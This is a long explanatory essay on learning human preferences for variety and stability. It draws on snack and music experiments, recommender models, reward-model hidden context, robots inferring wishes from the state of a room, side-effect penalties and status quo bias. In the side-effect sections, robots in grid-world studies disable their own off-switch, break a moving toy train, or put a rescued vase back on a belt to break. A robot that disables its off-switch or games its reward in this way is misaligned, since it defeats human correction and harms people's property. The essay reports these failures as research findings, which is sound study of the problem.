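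For each of 100 prompts, 50 people compared a grid of 16 of these pictures with 16 that Stable Diffusion had generated at random and a program had selected for matching the prompt. People judged the new method's set more diverse in 66.7% of the evaluations and the other set more diverse in 24.8%. They preferred the new set in 58.4% and the other in 31.9%. On prompts that combined two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, people judged the new method's set more accurate in 52.8% of cases and the other in 40.6%. A more varied set was more likely to include some pictures with both colours right.

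In the same year, *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed a similar method and tested it on a standard suite of tasks for such search algorithms. The learned measure matched human requirements much better than measures derived from the data without feedback. Cao and colleagues' later reward uses a general-purpose embedding to determine which replies differ, but a measure learned from human feedback could in principle replace that embedding.

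Similarity judgments show what a person considers different, but not whether she wants variety. Someone who says that two pictures of bears look alike may want both, or only one. In their image experiment, Ding and colleagues set the amount of variety themselves by choosing a map of 20 by 20 cells, which can hold up to 400 different pictures.

### Who decides how much variety is enough?

In all of these methods, the user or developer sets the amount of variety through a probability limit, α, ρ, λ or the size of a grid. To learn the amount from people instead, researchers would have to ask them to choose between sets of outputs that differ in variety, because judgments of single outputs can miss a preference for variety entirely.

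Among the experiments described above, only Ding and colleagues' image study asked people which whole set of images they preferred, and it used their answers to evaluate the method, not to train it. So there is very little evidence here about how much variety people want. The study paid one US cent for each evaluation, so some people may have answered without looking closely.

Its results still suggest that more variety is not always better. The new set was judged more diverse in 66.7% of the evaluations but preferred in only 58.4%, so in at least 8% someone judged it more diverse without preferring it. Some of these answers may have been careless, and others may have reflected the quality of particular pictures.

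A developer could investigate this by training versions of a model with different values of ρ and asking people to choose between sets of ten answers from each. This should take relatively few questions because there is only one setting to learn. The sets would need to be about equally good on average, or people might prefer the less varied set only because its answers were better. The developer would also have to repeat the comparison for different kinds of request, because people want more variety for some than for others.

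Showing people a set of outputs, even a well-chosen one, can test only the variety they notice in one sitting. A person may like seeing sixteen different bears on a screen but want the illustrations for her weekly newsletter to look the same from month to month.

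## Variety over time: snacks, music and recommendation logs

The amount of variety a person likes in a grid of pictures may differ from the amount she wants from one week to the next. Psychologists have studied variety over time mainly with snacks and songs, and have found that people often plan more variety than they want when the time comes.

### Three snacks, three occasions

Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, compared people who chose several items at once for later with people who chose each item just before consuming it. In one experiment, people chose a snack for each of three days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose each snack on the day.

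Simonson attributed the difference partly to uncertainty about future tastes and partly to a wish to keep the decision simple. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, tested several explanations on 378 students in weekly university classes. The students chose among six snacks, including Snickers bars, peanuts and tortilla chips. In the main group that chose in advance, 25 of 56 students took three different snacks, compared with 3 of the 41 who chose week by week.

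Students who tasted all six snacks beforehand planned just as much variety as those who didn't, which suggests they weren't planning variety because they were unsure which snacks they liked. Part of Simonson's explanation could still hold, because people can't learn from tasting peanuts today what they will feel like eating in two weeks. Read and Loewenstein tested whether the weekly choosers had wanted variety too but forgotten what they had eaten. They told one group about all three choices at the start and reminded them of their earlier picks, and these students chose hardly more variety than the other weekly choosers.

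When the later dates arrived, the researchers asked the students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer something else, though nobody could switch. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 47 were content with their plan and 37 wanted at least one change. Of those 37, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned, whereas arbitrary changes among the six snacks would more often have added variety.

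Committing to a snack for each date is also unlike most shopping. Someone who stocks her fridge with three flavours of yogurt can decide each morning which to eat, so buying variety keeps her options open. But if she turns out to want the same flavour every day, she will run out of it and be left with the others. Read and Loewenstein describe a party where the host provided several good beers, and the guests quickly finished one brand and left the rest.

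### Why plans overshoot

People plan too much variety partly because they imagine the occasions as closer together than they will be, and so expect to be more tired of their favourite than they turn out to be. Read and Loewenstein call this time contraction. Among students who picked two snacks of one kind and one of another, 65% of those who chose in advance put the odd one in the middle, as if to take a rest from the favourite. Of those who chose week by week, 28% did so, and a random order would put it there a third of the time.

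In a second experiment, 122 graduate students made hypothetical snack choices. Those who first chose for three consecutive weeks picked an average of 2.17 different snacks, and then 2.22 for three consecutive days. Those who chose for the days first picked 2.32 different snacks for the days but only 1.90 for the weeks. People seemed to know that a week is long enough to stop being tired of a snack, but they used this knowledge only when the contrast with days brought it to mind. In a smaller experiment with real snacks, the difference between groups was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

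People also treat choices differently when they face them together rather than separately, which Read and Loewenstein call choice bracketing. On Halloween in 1993, children at two neighbouring houses chose between two similar chocolate bars. All 13 children who took two bars at one house took one of each. Of the 25 who took one bar at each house, 12 ended up with different bars, about as many as if they had chosen at random. The choices at the two houses were less than a minute apart and the children ate nothing in between, so boredom with one bar cannot explain the difference.

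These results complicate the advice to ask people about whole patterns of decisions, because a question about a sequence can bring out a wish for variety that people won't have later. A designer can reduce this effect by stating how far apart the occasions are and by asking again when each one arrives. But asking can also change what people choose. Another group of students chose one snack and predicted their choices for the following weeks. They predicted less variety than students who chose in advance, but more than students who chose each week. Their later choices were about as varied as they had predicted. Read and Loewenstein suspect that the students treated their predictions as plans.

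### The gap between helpings

Whether people find repetition dull depends heavily on how long they wait between repeats. In *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011), 106 people picked their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Some then heard their top choice nine times, and others heard a random mix of the three. People enjoyed the mix more when the songs played without a break, but they enjoyed the repeated favourite more when there was a one-minute gap between songs.

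Planners tend to overlook this gap. In the next experiment, 70 students built ten-piece playlists from a library of nine classical pieces. Students who chose everything in advance picked more variety than those who chose piece by piece, but only when there were two-minute gaps between pieces. With the gaps, they also enjoyed their playlists less. In a third experiment, people chose beach photographs for 16 showings, with gaps of up to 90 seconds. Those who planned their slideshow chose about as many different photographs whatever the gap, while those who chose as they went picked fewer as the gap lengthened. The statistical evidence for this difference was weak, but the evidence that planners enjoyed their slideshows less at longer gaps was clearer.

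A minute's break doesn't relieve every kind of boredom. Galak and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which people ate the same pasta dish once a week for ten weeks and grew considerably tired of it. Repetition can also increase liking. Read and Loewenstein describe a study in which people who ate yogurt every day for a week expected to like it less by the end, but they liked it more. A designer therefore can't assume that people recover from boredom with a dinner at the rate measured for songs.

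People may also choose more variety than they enjoy. Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001) found in *Which Is Better* that people most liked sets of audio tracks with little variety, but were more likely to pick varied sets when choosing both tracks at once. Galak and colleagues mention experiments in which people enjoyed repeating a preferred option more than switching, but remembered switching as more enjoyable. A music service could therefore reach different conclusions about how much variety a listener wants, depending on whether it learns from her plans, her skips or her end-of-year review.

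Momentary enjoyment isn't always the right standard. Someone who wants to broaden her taste in music may accept songs that she enjoys a little less. Read and Loewenstein think people often plan too much variety, but they suggest that planning many meals at once might help people eat the varied diet that nutritionists recommend. Whether a system should aim for momentary enjoyment depends on why a person wants variety, and choices alone don't show that.

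### Preferences that depend on what came before

Some preferences depend on facts about the world. For example, a person may want to believe a claim only if there are strong arguments for it. Other preferences depend on her recent experience. She may prefer oranges to apples only after a week of eating apples. If someone asks which fruit she prefers, her answer may be true but out of date by the weekend. She may also sincerely but wrongly predict that she will want an apple tomorrow. And she may want to be free to follow her tastes as they change, which a ranking of fruits can't express.

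A small model of satiation shows how much this can matter. Suppose option A is worth 10 to someone and option B is worth 8, but each loses 3 points for every time it appeared in the last two turns. The table shows the value she gets from repeating different patterns, once each pattern has settled.

| Pattern | Value of each turn | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| A, B | 7, 5 | 6 |
| A, A, B | 7, 7, 8 | 7.33 |
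| A, A, B, B | 10, 7, 8, 5 | 7.5 |

A ranking that ignores history puts A first, because A is worth more whenever both options are fresh. A system that follows this ranking always chooses A and gets 4 points a turn. Strict alternation is better but still loses much of A's value, because A is never left unchosen for two turns in a row.

If she chooses for herself, she might take whichever option is worth more at the moment. Her choices then follow the pattern A, A, B, with an average of 7.33, and A makes up two-thirds of her log. If a service fits a Bradley-Terry model to this log and ignores her earlier choices, A gets the higher score. Always recommending A would give her little more than half of what she got by choosing for herself. Drawing each suggestion at random, with A two-thirds of the time, would match the proportions in her log but not the order of her choices. Her average would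 be 6, because random draws sometimes put several As in a row.

The best pattern requires her to sometimes accept a lower value now for a higher one later. After A, A, B, she would get 7 from another A and only 5 from another B. But if she takes B again, A recovers fully and is worth 10 on the next turn. Someone who always takes the option with the higher immediate value never discovers this.

### A recommender that waits

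Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018), in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, built a recommender around this idea. Their system summarises the recent past with one number for each film genre, which they call its recency. A genre that the system recommended at the last turn gets 1 point, at the turn before that 1/2, at the turn before that 1/3, and so on up to a limit. If the last film was a comedy and so was the one three turns ago, comedy has a recency of 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. The expected rating of a genre is a polynomial in its recency, for example

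expected rating = c₀ + c₁ × recency + c₂ × recency²

with separate coefficients for each genre. This allows some genres to lose their appeal immediately and others to gain appeal before they lose it.

Warlop and colleagues tested whether real ratings follow such curves by sorting each user's ratings in a public film dataset by time. Average ratings for comedy, action and thrillers fell as recency rose. Ratings for drama rose at first, as if viewers were discovering the genre, and fell once they had seen a lot of it recently. Curves with powers up to the fifth fitted well, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.81 and 0.91, while a straight line explained none of the variation in drama ratings.

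This supports the model but doesn't prove that viewers were bored. The dataset records when a user submitted a rating, which may be long after she saw the film. A user who rated a list of comedies starting with her favourites would also produce falling ratings, without being bored.

Reducing history to recency makes learning much easier. Four dinners chosen from 100 dishes have 100 million possible histories, but a system has to learn only 600 coefficients, six for each dish's fifth-degree curve. The algorithm estimates the curves while it recommends. It assumes the most favourable ratings that its data still allow, computes the best long-run sequence for those ratings, and recalculates once it has doubled its observations of some genre. Warlop and colleagues prove that the algorithm's average shortfall from the best possible sequence shrinks towards zero. Computing the best sequence still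 requires going through every possible history, so a long memory takes a lot of computation.

Their measure of recency counts turns and ignores the time between them. A comedy watched last night and one watched last month count the same if the user has watched nothing since. The song experiments suggest that this omission can be serious, because a gap of one minute was enough to reverse people's preference. Replacing turns with hours or days would be a natural change, though each kind of item might need its own rate of recovery. The designer also decides what counts as a repeat. A viewer who is tired of one director's comedies may be happy with another's, and a model given only genres can't learn this.

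### Recent history as hidden context

Most reward models receive no record of what the person has recently consumed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. Their examples include a rater's identity and income, and the day of the week. They don't discuss recent consumption, but it fits the definition.

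They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory, if every pair of options is equally common in the data. An option's Borda count here is its average chance of being preferred in a comparison, so it reflects how often the option wins but not by how much.

Suppose that before every turn, someone asks the woman with the pattern A, A, B which option she prefers. On two turns out of three, A is worth 7 and B is worth 5, so she picks A. On the third, A is worth 4 and B is worth 8, so she picks B. Both options are worth 6 on average, but A gets the higher score because it wins more often. Her answers would be the same if B were only one point better than A on the third turn. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons,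 even with unlimited data.

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. In one version, each option's score follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that a person chooses A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A wide curve suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the option's value. The researchers summarise this for a whole dataset as the share of variation in scores that comes from the options themselves. They tested the measure on comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. When the model didn't know which was which, the share was 0.53. Separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness gave 0.89 and 0.77. The method had picked up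 the mixture of standards without any labels for it.

With only two options, fitting the model would reveal very little about a wish for variety. If A wins two-thirds of the time, the data fit a gap of 0.43 between the means when the square root in the formula is 1, and a gap of 4.3 when it is 10. The spread is easier to estimate with many options, because an option whose value varies widely will surprisingly often lose to much worse options and beat much better ones. The engineer would then know that something was missing from the model, but not whether it was the person's recent history, her mood or a second person using the account.

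The method also treats the scores of A and B as varying independently. In the satiation example they move in opposite directions, since A's score is lowest when B is freshest, and a recommender needs to capture this link. The method also could not distinguish Nadia, who wants two occasions to differ, from Tom, who wants them to match, because it would estimate the same curves for both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a cautious system could judge each option by the low end of its range. This worked fairly well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for a cautious version of their model. The same caution could work badly for dinners, because it would favour a dish that is always worth 5 over one that is worth 10 when fresh and 4 when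 repeated, even though the second dish would be the better choice once a week. Adding the last few dinners to the model's input would work better.

### Mixed lists for people who want one thing

A service can also have good reason to offer variety to someone with no taste for it. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, model a user who wants exactly one type of item at a given moment, while the service knows only how likely each type is. For example, suppose a viewer wants type A with probability 0.6 and type B with probability 0.4. A film of the type she wants pleases her half of the time, and a film of the other type never does. If the service shows her two films, the chance that at least one pleases her is

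two As: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45

one of each: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50

The second A helps only if she wants A and dislikes the first one, while a B helps whenever she wants B and likes the film.

The mixed pair is better because she needs only one good film. Uncertainty alone would not make it better. If she had time to watch both films and the service wanted to maximise the number she liked, two As would give 0.6 liked films on average and the mixed pair only 0.5. Common accuracy measures count every good item in a list, even those the user will never get to. Peng and colleagues argue that this is partly why accuracy and variety appear to conflict.

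Longer lists can be more varied than the user's own tastes. With ten films, the best list in this example has five of each type. Peng and colleagues prove that the shares become equal as the list grows, whatever the probabilities, as long as every film of the right type is equally likely to please. Under other assumptions, the best mix can match the probabilities exactly, or lean further towards the more likely type if a few items are far better than the rest. Shops may even give more space to what fewer customers want. More people buy milk than ice cream, but most milk buyers are happy with a small selection, while ice-cream buyers have particular tastes.

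This kind of variety fades as the service learns what the viewer wants. Once the probability that she wants A exceeds two-thirds, two As are a better pair than one of each. A viewer who values variety for its own sake would still want the mixed pair. A good response to mixed lists therefore doesn't show that users want to watch a variety of films, because they may just be finding the one film they were looking for.

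Satiation can also look like uncertainty about what a person wants. If a service ignores history, the woman who follows the pattern A, A, B seems to want A with probability two-thirds and B with probability one-third. A mixed list covers both possibilities, but her next choice could be predicted from her last two.

### What engagement can show

Holtz and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment on Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations increased engagement and reduced the diversity of what each user listened to. This may have been good for listeners, because a service that is better at guessing their existing tastes has less need to hedge by recommending a variety of podcasts. But the recommendations may also have made people tire of their favourites, as in the example where A drops from 10 points to 4. Higher engagement is compatible with both explanations, especially if boredom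 takes longer to build up than the experiment lasted.

Telling them apart takes unusual data. Warlop and colleagues wanted records that follow the same users over time as they use several recommenders at different rates. The records also had to show which recommender made each suggestion. They found most public datasets unsuitable. A streaming service could produce such records by randomly varying how soon it recommends a genre again, then tracking what users choose next and whether they still subscribe months later.

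## Stability: a robot, a vase and what the state of a room reveals

A music log can show that a listener has tired of a song, but not that she wants the vase in her hallway to stay intact, because nobody offers her a choice between an intact vase and a broken one. She is also unlikely to mention the vase when she sends a robot to the door. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people easily forget such wishes because the world already satisfies them. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door has no reason to walk around the vase, just as an optimiser has no reason to preserve any attribute missing from its goal.

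A designer could ask Alice about vases, but would also have to ask about lamps, carpets and the cat. Shah and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI in which a description of an action has to cover everything that stays the same as well as what changes.

### What an intact vase shows

Shah and colleagues propose using the state of the room as evidence of what people value. If Alice has walked past a fragile vase for months and it is still standing, she has probably been taking care not to knock it over.

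Suppose a robot begins with even odds that Alice cares about the vase. If she cares, the chance that it would still be intact is 0.95, and if she doesn't, the chance is 0.10. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief that she cares should rise to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.90

If Alice has only just moved in, the vase would probably be intact either way. If the chances of its being intact are 0.99 and 0.90, the robot's belief rises only to 0.52. An intact vase is stronger evidence the longer Alice has lived there. If she had lived there twice as long as in the first case, with the same risks throughout, the chances would be 0.95² and 0.10², and the belief would reach 0.99.

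A robot can't learn a person's preference from the state of a room if the room would look the same either way. In Shah and colleagues' example, Alice may like or dislike walking on the carpet, but her steps leave no trace on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that wears when people walk on it. If it is still pristine, people must have avoided walking on it, and a robot can infer that it should too. The paper treats the room's state as the residents' implicit choice among all the states it could have been in.

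To turn this idea into an algorithm, Shah and colleagues assume that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. They also assume that she usually picks better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. With two actions available, her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, where an action's score is roughly the total reward she can expect after taking it. The probability of the room is then

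P(room | weights) = sum of P(past behaviour | weights) over all behaviour that leads to this room

The algorithm looks for the weights that make the room's current state most probable, starting from a mild assumption that they are near zero. If its current weights imply that Alice likes broken vases, it predicts that she would have broken this one. The vase is intact, so the algorithm lowers the weight on broken vases.

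### Tests in small worlds

The researchers tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where the robot's instructions left out some of what Alice wanted. They added the inferred reward to the instructed one and tuned the balance between them. They compared this with two other methods. The first penalised any change to the room's features. The second, relative reachability, comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) and penalises a robot for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

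| Test | Instructions alone | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the path | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the instructions reward keeping it running | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
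| Train needs a battery, but the instructions don't mention it | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

If a designer takes stability to mean that nothing may change, the robot can do damage. A moving toy train keeps changing its location, so the robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train to stop it. The algorithm that modeled Alice's past actions put no weight on the train's location, because it did not help explain the state of the room.

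In the battery test, keeping the train running requires using up a battery, which both penalties count as damage. From the missing battery and the running train, the inference algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain why she had used one. This mistake did no harm in the test, but a robot with other ways of getting rid of batteries might act on it.

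The algorithm failed to protect the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it on her way to her goal, so its survival was no evidence of whether she cared about it. The robot did avoid the vase when the algorithm was less certain about Alice's past and considered every possible starting point for her, because some of her possible routes then passed the vase.

The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been acting in the room. It learns little if its guess is too short, while a guess that is too long still lets it learn what to leave alone but can make it miss things she wants done. Two apples in a basket suggest some interest in apples if Alice has had only a few moments to pick them, and very little if she has had all day. The researchers designed the test worlds to illustrate the method's properties, so these results don't show how often it would work in a real home.

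### From grids to simulated bodies

Adding up every possible past is feasible on a small grid but not in most realistic settings. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to work backwards from the observed state. The networks predict the last action and the state before it, then repeat this for several steps. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the earliest predicted state, using its current estimate of the person's reward, and adjusts that estimate until the forward and backward simulations have similar features.

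The new method, with features supplied by hand, produced the right behaviour in every grid world where the original had. Lindner and colleagues also tested it on simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah". The method had to infer the task from snapshots of a cheetah that a conventional algorithm had trained to run. The snapshots included the speeds of the joints as well as their positions.

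For running backwards, the conventionally trained cheetah scored 13,361. The new method scored 5,730 from one snapshot. A much simpler method, which just rewarded the cheetah for staying similar to the snapshot, scored 12,443. But on a pole-balancing task, the simpler method scored 6 out of 1,000 and the new method scored 303. Only the new method came close to reproducing a cheetah balancing on its front leg, and its cheetah sometimes fell over. Lindner and colleagues judged that skill by watching videos, because no true reward was available.

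Keeping things as they are can therefore work well as a rule when one snapshot shows most of what matters, but poorly when the person's actions matter more. The experiments with simulated bodies concerned skills. Lindner and colleagues say their method could also help robots avoid side effects, but they tested this only in the grid worlds.

### What the room cannot tell

The inference requires the robot to know how the world works. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the vase is intact because Alice kept it that way or because it is unbreakable. The robot also needs features that can represent what she cares about. The researchers supplied both in the 2019 tests. In the later experiments, networks learned the features and the backward models, but the method still needed a simulator, and Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train.

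Even a perfect simulator would not reveal every wish for stability, because people do nothing to preserve some of the things they want to last. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there. Similarly, someone may hope the corner bakery will stay but seldom buy bread there. Other customers keep it open, so its survival is not evidence of her wish.

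People also live with things they do not want. Lindner and colleagues mention a man whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose Alice has an ugly vase. If she doesn't care about it, she would throw it out, but there is a 0.80 chance that she hasn't got round to it yet. If she does care, the chance of finding it intact is still 0.95. A robot that finds the vase intact should then raise its probability that she cares from 0.50 to only 0.54. An algorithm that doesn't allow for procrastination would give a much higher probability.

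Most homes and workplaces also have more than one occupant. The methods assume that one person shaped the room, but its state may be a compromise or reflect the wishes of whoever had the most control. If a landlord forbids a tenant to paint the walls, a robot can infer little about the tenant's taste from the wall colour.

### Protecting options without learning what matters

Side-effect penalties avoid having to work out why things are as they are. Relative reachability measures how easily the robot could get the world into each possible state. In one version, a state that takes n steps to reach counts as

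reachability = discount^n

where the discount is slightly below 1. If breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, the reachability of those states falls to zero and the robot pays a penalty. Nobody has to tell it that vases are valuable.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalise this from states to goals. They give the robot a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue but must remain able to pursue. The penalty for an action is

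penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

where Q is the most reward the robot could expect to earn for that goal after the action. The robot then maximises

task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The scale is usually the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, so the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't affect the result. The designer chooses λ.

Suppose the robot could earn 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, but 10, 2 and 5 after walking through the vase. The penalty is 0 + 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. With λ at 0.67, breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by 0.67 × 7/24, or about 0.20. If reaching the door earns 1, a short detour around the vase will usually be worthwhile.

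The auxiliary goals don't have to describe what the person wants. Turner and colleagues generated 30 of them at random for each trial and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They explain that abilities tend to be correlated. For example, damaging a factory's equipment makes it harder to produce many different things, including whatever the owner turns out to want.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, and the robot achieved the best available outcome in all of them. It avoided bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, blocking a pallet that was on its way to someone, and pushing a crate into a corner from which it could not retrieve it. It also rescued a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. Relative reachability failed the tests with the off-switch and the conveyor belt, though they think better design choices would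 fix this.

One such choice is to penalise increases in ability as well as decreases. A robot that stops people from switching it off keeps more options open, so a penalty on lost options alone does not discourage this. The robot also needs a baseline with which to compare the effects of its actions:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| How things were at the start | The robot interferes with ordinary change, such as the pallet's movement |
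| How things would be if the robot had never acted | The robot rescues the vase, collects its reward, then puts it back on the belt to break |
| How things would be if the robot stopped acting now | The robot can miss delayed effects unless it simulates several steps ahead |

Turner and colleagues use the last of these baselines. Their successful robot looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without that model disabled its off-switch unless λ was above 1.

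A λ that high can also discourage the robot from finishing its task. In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the robot can earn nothing on any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. With λ at 0.67 this is 0.33, but with λ at 1.2 it is −0.2, so the robot does better by never finishing. A designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the robot becomes useful, but each reduction also weakens the penalty for side effects.

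The penalties also block changes that people want, as in the battery test. Shah and colleagues argue that this is a consequence of not learning which effects matter. Someone who asks a robot to clear out an attic, for example, wants it to do something irreversible.

A less obvious weakness is that these methods protect people's options, while people who want stability often want to keep what they already have. A robot that rearranges someone's bookshelves every night can always put the books back, so it loses few options and incurs little penalty. With a discount of 0.996, an arrangement ten steps away still counts as 96% reachable. The owner may be furious anyway. The robot could also replace her grandmother's vase with an identical one without penalty, unless one of the auxiliary goals distinguished the two. And because doing nothing carries no penalty, the robot has no reason to water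 a dying plant.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method scales to complex environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q values with any scoring function and adjusts λ while the system is running. It controls how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run by using conformal methods, statistical techniques that can guarantee a limit on the rate of errors. This could spare a designer from guessing λ, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable. The tests in grid worlds also provide little evidence about the side effects of language models that edit files or manage calendars. Such a model would need a useful measure of what its actions put at risk, and listing every possible state of someone's files is infeasible.

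### A preference for the way things are

In 1985, the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers complained so much that the company brought the old drink back. According to *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015), they objected to losing the old drink, not to the taste of the new one. A taste test can show which drink people prefer to sip, but not whether they want it to replace the other. The same problem arises when users are attached to a particular version of ChatGPT.

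Psychologists and economists often treat such reactions as a bias. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser (1988) asked people whether they would invest an inheritance in shares of a moderate-risk company, shares of a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. They told some people only that they had inherited money, and told others that much of it was already in one of these investments and that changing it would cost almost nothing. People chose an option much more often when it was the existing investment. Nebel reports that they found the same tendency for the colour of a new car, even though the status quo colour was arbitrary.

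*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study that found a similar pattern with a service people already used. Researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep theirs, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

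Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an *inappropriate* preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Nebel uses the term for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and leaves open whether this is a mistake. The experiments measure the tendency, so showing that it is inappropriate takes further argument.

Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect the mistake. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse, they ask whether decreasing it would make things better. If she rejects both changes, she should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Most levels of a quantity are not better than the levels just above and below them, so it is reasonable to suspect bias if she gives no explanation. Their main example is human intelligence, which many people would not want raised by genetic engineering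 but would not want lowered either.

The test has good answers. The burden of switching may outweigh the benefit, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system. A change may also risk serious harm, or evolution may already have found a good level, as with the size of the heart relative to the body. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that the status quo bias itself may have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord respond to evolutionary arguments by saying that people now live in conditions very different from those they evolved in, and that evolution favours reproduction rather than happiness.

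Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with transition costs and risk. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave everyone more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. They argue that if it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

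The tests are most useful for quantities that can go up or down, such as the size of text on a screen. They are harder to apply to the vase, because breaking it has no opposite that we could use to judge whether Alice is right to want it whole. They also don't directly address a preference for one particular vase over an equally good replacement.

### Reasons to keep a particular thing

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends such a preference in *Rescuing conservatism*. He argues for a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. A person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not merely for the amount of value it contains. She can also value it for its special relation to her. Cohen also suggests that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything.

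Nebel illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. Even if the new family were just as good, Job would have reason to regret losing the old one. Cohen extends something like this attitude to works of art, institutions and ways of life. Fewer people will share the intuition in these cases, and a critic might say that love justifies special treatment of one's own family but not of every valuable thing that exists.

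If Cohen is right, someone can sometimes pass the reversal test by saying that a change in either direction would destroy something valuable. Cohen thought the test did not apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord were discussing the value of consequences and he was not. Nebel disagrees, arguing that an outcome can be better partly because people have done what they had reason to do, including preserving valuable things. On this view, some status quo bias is rational.

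The principle gives no reason to preserve an injustice, and other reasons can outweigh it. Cohen declined to say how much weight it should have, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, partly disagrees with that refusal. The weight matters for a robot, which will discard the vase for a slightly better one if the weight is too low and never clear the attic if it is too high.

Other philosophers try to explain Cohen's examples without his principle, and a learning system would need different information under each explanation. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that a consequentialist can explain many of the examples by counting historical significance as a source of value. A reward model might then need only a description of each object's history. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached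 to things in their lives, sometimes to things of fairly neutral value, and that breaking these attachments is painful. A system would then have to learn who is attached to what. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues that certain properties of a thing can directly justify preserving it, so there is no need to defend status quo bias. A system would then have to recognise those properties, whether or not anyone in the house was attached to the thing.

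### Why choices cannot settle the question

In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers gave some students a decorated mug and others a large chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had. Suppose the groups were equal in size and 90% of each kept their gift. Then half of all the students ended up with a mug and half with chocolate. A Bradley-Terry model that ignores what each student already had would give the gifts equal scores and predict that half the students would swap.

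An engineer can correct this by adding a bonus for whatever the person already has. To predict that 90% will keep their gift, the bonus must satisfy

exp(bonus) / (exp(bonus) + 1) = 0.90

which gives a bonus of about 2.2 points. The model now predicts the choices correctly and can represent at least a simple wish for stability. Nebel describes a similar idea from behavioural economics, in which people's preferences depend on a reference point. Someone may prefer x to y when she has x, and y to x when she has y, without contradicting herself at any one time.

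But the bonus does not explain why people keep what they have. One person may keep a mug because her father drank from it, another because the new one might leak, another because swapping is a nuisance, and another out of habit. Bostrom and Ord suggest that the students may have quickly formed an emotional attachment to their gifts, in which case keeping them need not have been irrational.

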